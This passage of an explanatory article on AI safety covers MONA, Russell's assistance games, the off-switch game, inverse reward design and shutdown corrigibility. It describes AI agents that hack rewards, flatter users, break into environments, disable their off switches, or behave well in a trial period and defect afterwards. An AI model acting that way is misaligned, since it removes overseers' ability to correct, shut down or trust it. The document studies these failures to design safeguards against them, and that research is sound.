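MONA does not prevent hacks that need only one step. In the test-writing task, the agent could still write a program that stores the expected answers to its own tests. MONA would also not prevent a chatbot from flattering its users, because it does so in single replies. An agent also still has a reason to mislead the overseer about its current action. Farquhar and colleagues consider single-step hacks easier to detect, and suggest combining MONA with better supervision methods.

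How well MONA works depends largely on what counts as a step. Designers should keep each step small enough for people to check reliably, but a more capable agent can do more damage in a single step, such as writing one long program. MONA might have helped with OpenAI's agent that broke into another environment to copy a software library. If OpenAI had used MONA and treated the break-in as a separate step, training would have reinforced the break-in only if an overseer had approved of it. An overseer who judged the whole attempt as one step might have noticed only a working library.

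The method also loses good strategies that people do not understand. When DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, move 37 of the second game looked like a mistake to expert commentators until later play showed its strength. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. In theory the loss can be small. If the approval equals the true long-term value of each action, MONA finds the best policy, and if it equals the value of letting a human expert take over afterwards, MONA does at least as well as the expert. Real overseers' approval will be less accurate than either of these values. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues judged that MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and advised developers to try better monitoring first.

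MONA removes the reward for hacks that take several steps, but this does not guarantee that an agent will avoid them. A language model may already have habits or goals from earlier training that lead it to pursue such hacks, and it can plan many steps ahead while writing a single answer.

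## Leaving the objective uncertain: assistance games and the off switch

Quantilisers, penalties and short horizons all limit what an agent can do with an objective that may be wrong. Stuart Russell instead proposes a machine that treats no written objective as final. It works for people whose preferences it has to discover, so it has a reason to ask them questions and let them switch it off.

### Russell's three principles

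Russell set out three principles in his book *Human Compatible* and explained them in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

1. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At first, it does not know for certain what those preferences are.
3. Whatever it learns about them comes ultimately from human behaviour.

Under the first principle, a machine has no separate goal of self-preservation and should keep itself in working order only because people benefit from it. Russell adds that people do not want to become helpless, so a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to tie someone's shoelaces, as parents do once a child is old enough.

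In Russell's view, the second principle is what makes the machine safer. A machine that is certain of its objective will ignore people who shout that it is destroying the world, because the shouting does not change how its plan scores against that objective. An uncertain machine will treat the shouting as evidence that it has misunderstood the objective.

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) counts commands, requests, permission and even inaction, along with ordinary choices, as evidence of what people want. Interpreting this evidence takes some knowledge of people. Someone taking money from a cash machine probably wants the money, but someone who steps back and does it again in front of a film camera is probably an actor.

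Leaving the objective uncertain makes a difference only if people keep supplying information about what they want while the machine runs. If the machine can learn nothing more, the best it can do is maximise the average of the objectives it considers possible, which is itself a fixed objective.

### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into a mathematical model. They called it a CIRL game, after the paper's title, but most researchers now call it an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same environment, and both try to maximise the expected value of

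R(s₀, h₀, r₀; θ) + γR(s₁, h₁, r₁; θ) + γ²R(s₂, h₂, r₂; θ) + …

Here sₖ is the state of the world at step k, hₖ and rₖ are the human's and the robot's actions, and γ is the discount factor. The parameter θ describes the human's preferences, which only the human observes, but both players know how likely each value of θ was at the start. The robot's reward depends on θ, not on a number it reads from a screen, so in this model the robot gains nothing by faking that number.

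Assistance games build on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. A robot that watched someone get coffee every morning and adopted the inferred reward function as its own would try to get coffee for itself, whereas a robot in an assistance game would try to get coffee for the person.

The person also has a reason to teach the robot their preferences. In one example, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then chooses to make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, the person very slightly prefers staples.

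| The person makes | Value | The robot then makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

Making two staples is the better choice for someone working alone, but it leads the robot to think that the person much prefers staples. With the best pair of strategies, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, and the robot infers from this choice that θ is in that range.

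Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation where a robot learned to navigate a grid from a demonstration. An expert who maximised their own reward went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. When the expert's demonstration was designed to teach, the expert visited other good areas too, and the robot performed better across 500 random reward functions.

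The robot therefore has to know how the person chooses their actions. One item of each means that θ is exactly 0.5 if the robot assumes the person is working as though alone, but only that θ is near 0.5 if it assumes the person is teaching. What the robot learns from one action thus depends on the person's entire policy, which *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) calls a distinctive feature of assistance games. The mathematical solution lets the two players agree on their policies beforehand, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit is infeasible with real people.

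### The off-switch game

Russell's usual example of the danger in a fixed objective is a robot told to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a robot would leave the switch alone. In the game, a robot considering an action can take it at once, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting a person either allow it or switch the robot off.

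Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability p and −10 otherwise, and switching off is worth 0. The person knows which it is but makes the wrong decision with probability ε. Acting at once is worth

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

If the robot defers, it gains 10 when the action is good and the person allows it, and loses 10 when the action is bad and the person allows it by mistake. Deferring is therefore worth

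10p(1 − ε) − 10(1 − p)ε = 10p − 10ε

Deferring beats acting exactly when ε is below 1 − p.

| p | Acting | Deferring to a person who never errs | Deferring to a person who errs 10% of the time | Error rate above which the robot stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 1% |

At p = 0.6 the robot has a lot to gain from the person's judgement, so it will defer even to someone quite unreliable. At p = 0.99 it will defer only to someone who is wrong less than 1 percent of the time, and deferring even to a perfect judge gains it just 0.1.

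The condition ε < 1 − p holds exactly when an objection from the person would convince the robot that the action is probably bad. A robot that would still think the action was good after hearing the objection has no reason to give the person a veto.

The robot's incentive to defer can disappear quickly. Suppose p, the probability that the action is good, starts at 0.6 and the person errs 10 percent of the time. If the person approves the action once, the odds that it is good rise from 1.5 to 1 to 13.5 to 1, and p becomes about 0.93. An objection the next day would only bring the odds back to 1.5 to 1, which still favour acting, so after a single approval the robot would disable the switch rather than let the person judge the action again.

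Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person never errs, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the robot believes, because free information cannot make a rational decision-maker worse off on average. Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. But if the robot is certain of the action's value, any chance of human error makes deferring worse than the best alternative.

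They also derived a formula for the case where the robot's belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of deferring over the next best option is

σ² × s − |μ| × c

where c is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess, and s measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value rises. If lightning were as likely to switch the robot off during good actions as during bad ones, s would be zero, and the robot would do better to protect itself. The same switch is valuable in the hands of someone who tends to press it at the right time.

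Sometimes a machine should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. Designers also cannot make a robot safe by making it as uncertain as possible about its objective. In the researchers' calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it defer more but do less good, and this loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

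### The written objective as evidence

A machine can learn from a written objective without taking it literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed treating a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. In their example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps that contain only dirt and grass, but it later encounters lava, which her reward function does not cover.

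The method assumes that designers tend to choose reward functions that produce good behaviour in the environment where they test them. If w is the true reward function and v the written one, the probability of writing v is proportional to

exp(β × average true reward, under w, of the behaviour that v produces in the test environment)

where β describes how good the designer is at the job. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from v to w. A true reward function that penalises lava and one that rewards it fit the written reward equally well, because the test maps had no lava. The robot therefore learns that the engineer prefers dirt to grass but remains as uncertain about lava as it was before.

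The robot also has to plan cautiously. Suppose it assigns equal probability to stepping on lava being worth −10, 0 or +10. The average is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward would cross the lava to save a step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot draw a sample of plausible reward functions and choose the path whose lowest reward across the sample is highest, so it goes round the lava.

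"Inverse Reward Design" tested this method in a grid world called Lavaland, where the training map had no lava and lava covered 5 percent of the test maps. Robots using the method entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. In another version, two sensors agreed on every square during training, but in testing one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The robot using the method headed for squares that both sensors identified as the target. The sensors' agreement in training resembles the boat race, where points and winning had seemed to go together.

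In harder versions, the robot saw each square only as 50 numbers, none of which directly indicated lava. The method still worked well when the designer's reward was a simple function of those numbers. All methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier often mistook lava for the target.

Caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that people would like, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would eventually have to ask its designer about such things. The method also needs a set of candidate reward functions that includes one close to correct, and it assumes that designers make fairly simple mistakes.

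### When the machine has learned enough

MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an uncertain machine defers only while it has something to learn, a problem known as "fully updated deference". People might tell an AI that it should let them shut it down because they know something about its goal that it does not. The AI could reply that it would do even better to study them until it knew this too, then carry on without them. The off-switch game leaves this out because the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

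One reply is that a machine no longer needs a human veto once it has learned what people want. Even then, the switch could be useful, because people may know facts about the world that the machine does not. The reply is of little help if the machine becomes confident of something false, because people would then need the switch most and the machine would have the least reason to let them use it.

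### When the machine's model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that may contain a programming error. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. Only the human knows the value of θ. In one robot in ten, a sign error changes the formula to 2 + 52θ. A robot with this error calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, so it prefers that action whatever the human advises.

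In 5 percent of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1. These cases reduce the expected result by 2.5, which is more than the game can pay, so no human strategy comes out ahead on average. Giving the robot an off switch does not help if it decides for itself whether to obey, because the faulty robot sees nothing to gain by stopping. Carey then tried several repairs:

| Design | What the faulty robot does | Best average result for the human |
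|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey | Carries on | Negative |
| Its code forces it to stop when told | Stops | 0.9 |
| As above, but it can take a route where the switch does not work | Takes that route | Negative |
| As above, with a large reward for stopping | Stops, but so do robots without the error | 0 |
| As above, with a reward for stopping equal to what it expects from carrying on | Stops if the other route costs slightly more, but avoids the switch if that route pays slightly more | Positive or negative |

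The theorems about deference do not apply here because they assume that the robot's beliefs about θ are correct given its evidence. Carey argues that an off switch is meant for when other safeguards have failed, so it should not depend on an error-free prior and reward function. He recommends a small, separate shutdown module with code simple enough to verify, in a robot that has no incentive to remove it. He thinks researchers could model such a robot using an assistance game.

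Checking the robot's model before trusting it may not be enough. Under one proposal, the robot obeys every order for a trial period and acts for itself afterwards only if its model predicted those orders well. Carey imagines a robot that represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts the human's orders perfectly throughout the trial, then performs the bad action every time.

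*Human Control* (2023) gives more precise conditions for safety than earlier work. It proves that an assistance-game agent will shut down appropriately if four conditions hold. Two of them are that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows everything the human has observed, and few real situations would meet both.

Researchers also disagree about how much obedience to require. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) cites the philosopher Elliott Thornley's requirement that an agent shut down when someone presses the button and neither prevent nor cause the pressing. The paper instead requires obedience only in specified circumstances, which would accommodate the case of the toddler in the car. It also allows an agent to encourage its own shutdown if carrying on would lead to catastrophe.

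### Is uncertainty another fixed objective?

Somebody still has to specify which preferences the machine considers possible, how likely each one is, and how behaviour reveals them. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the danger with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI is uncertain only about the colour, so no amount of evidence about colours will make it doubt that it should make paperclips.

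An error in the machine's starting probabilities is the easiest kind to correct, because enough evidence can outweigh it if the truth had some probability to begin with. The machine cannot learn a preference that its designers left out. It can also learn the wrong preferences from a false model of human behaviour, and further evidence may only make it more confident in them. Russell's example is a machine that watches someone lose at chess, assumes that people are perfectly rational, and concludes that the person wanted to lose.

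Designers can also make the machine uncertain about people's rationality. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a version of the assistance game in which the machine knows neither the person's tastes nor how often they make mistakes. The model still assumes that both players know the probability distributions behind those tastes and mistakes, so it still relies on a fixed specification, now of the distributions rather than the objective.

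An assistance robot is still an optimiser, so it too will favour plans whose value it overestimates. Its advantage over a robot with a fixed objective is that people can correct some of its errors while it runs, provided it recognises their actions as corrections.

Russell also acknowledges problems that no amount of careful engineering would settle. Preferences change, so a machine has to decide whether to serve a person as they are now or as they will be in ten years. It might influence people to want things that are easier to provide. And when it serves many people, it needs a way to weigh their conflicting preferences.

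Nearly all AI algorithms require somebody to supply a goal, so a researcher who uses one assumes in practice that people can state their objectives with certainty, even without believing it. Russell's argument therefore applies to this work even if, as some critics object, few researchers would defend that assumption. Research on human–robot interaction is a partial exception to the reliance on supplied goals. Even reward models usually stay fixed while developers optimise a language model against them.

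### Can anyone build such a machine?

Early assistance games were tiny, but *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) made it possible to solve larger ones, such as one in which a robot has to work out which recipe a person is making. In one solution, the person waits one turn instead of picking up an ingredient that might suggest the wrong recipe to the robot. According to the paper, even these larger games were far from the complexity of the real world.

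*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw et al., 2025) studies a much larger game, in which a person builds a structure in Minecraft and an assistant helps without knowing what the structure is. There are around 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures, so the assistant cannot keep a separate probability for each and has to generalise from the person's actions.

The paper trains the assistant with the kind of tree search that Go programs use, and tests it on new structures with a simulated person, a network trained to imitate people. The simulated person took about 158 actions per structure, and the assistant completed about 27 percent of the goal. It was more effective than an assistant trained with a carefully tuned version of PPO. Searching during the test made almost no difference, so most of the benefit came from training. The result shows that an assistant can handle uncertainty over a vast number of goals in practice,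 but a building in Minecraft is a much simpler goal than most human goals.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the idea to conversation. Its assistant represents the user's possible intentions in ordinary language and asks a question when the answer is worth more than the trouble of giving it. Suppose the right result is worth 10, the wrong one is worth nothing, and asking a question that settles the matter reduces that value by 1. If the assistant is 60 percent sure what the user wants, guessing is worth 6 and asking is worth 9, so it asks. If it is 95 percent sure, guessing is worth 9.5, so it does not ask. As in the off-switch game, a badly calibrated assistant will stop consulting people too early. The paper tests the assistant on simulated users who differ from the assistant's internal model of a user, which is more demanding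 than assuming that the model is right.

Designers can also start from a flawed objective and correct it with feedback, without specifying probabilities for every possible objective. The method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* learns a correction from comparisons with a reference policy. Training keeps the correction small for pairs of runs that the written reward already ranks correctly, and for the better run in each pair it ranks wrongly. Both limits weaken over successive rounds, so enough comparisons can override them.

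On the traffic, epidemic, diabetes and tomato tasks, this method matched or beat every alternative tested, including learning a reward from comparisons alone. After two rounds of corrections, it was clearly ahead on all but the traffic task. It also worked with a randomly initialised reference policy. The comparisons came from a formula based on the true reward plus some random noise, so the experiments did not include people who are consistently mistaken about what they see. On the diabetes task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse again.
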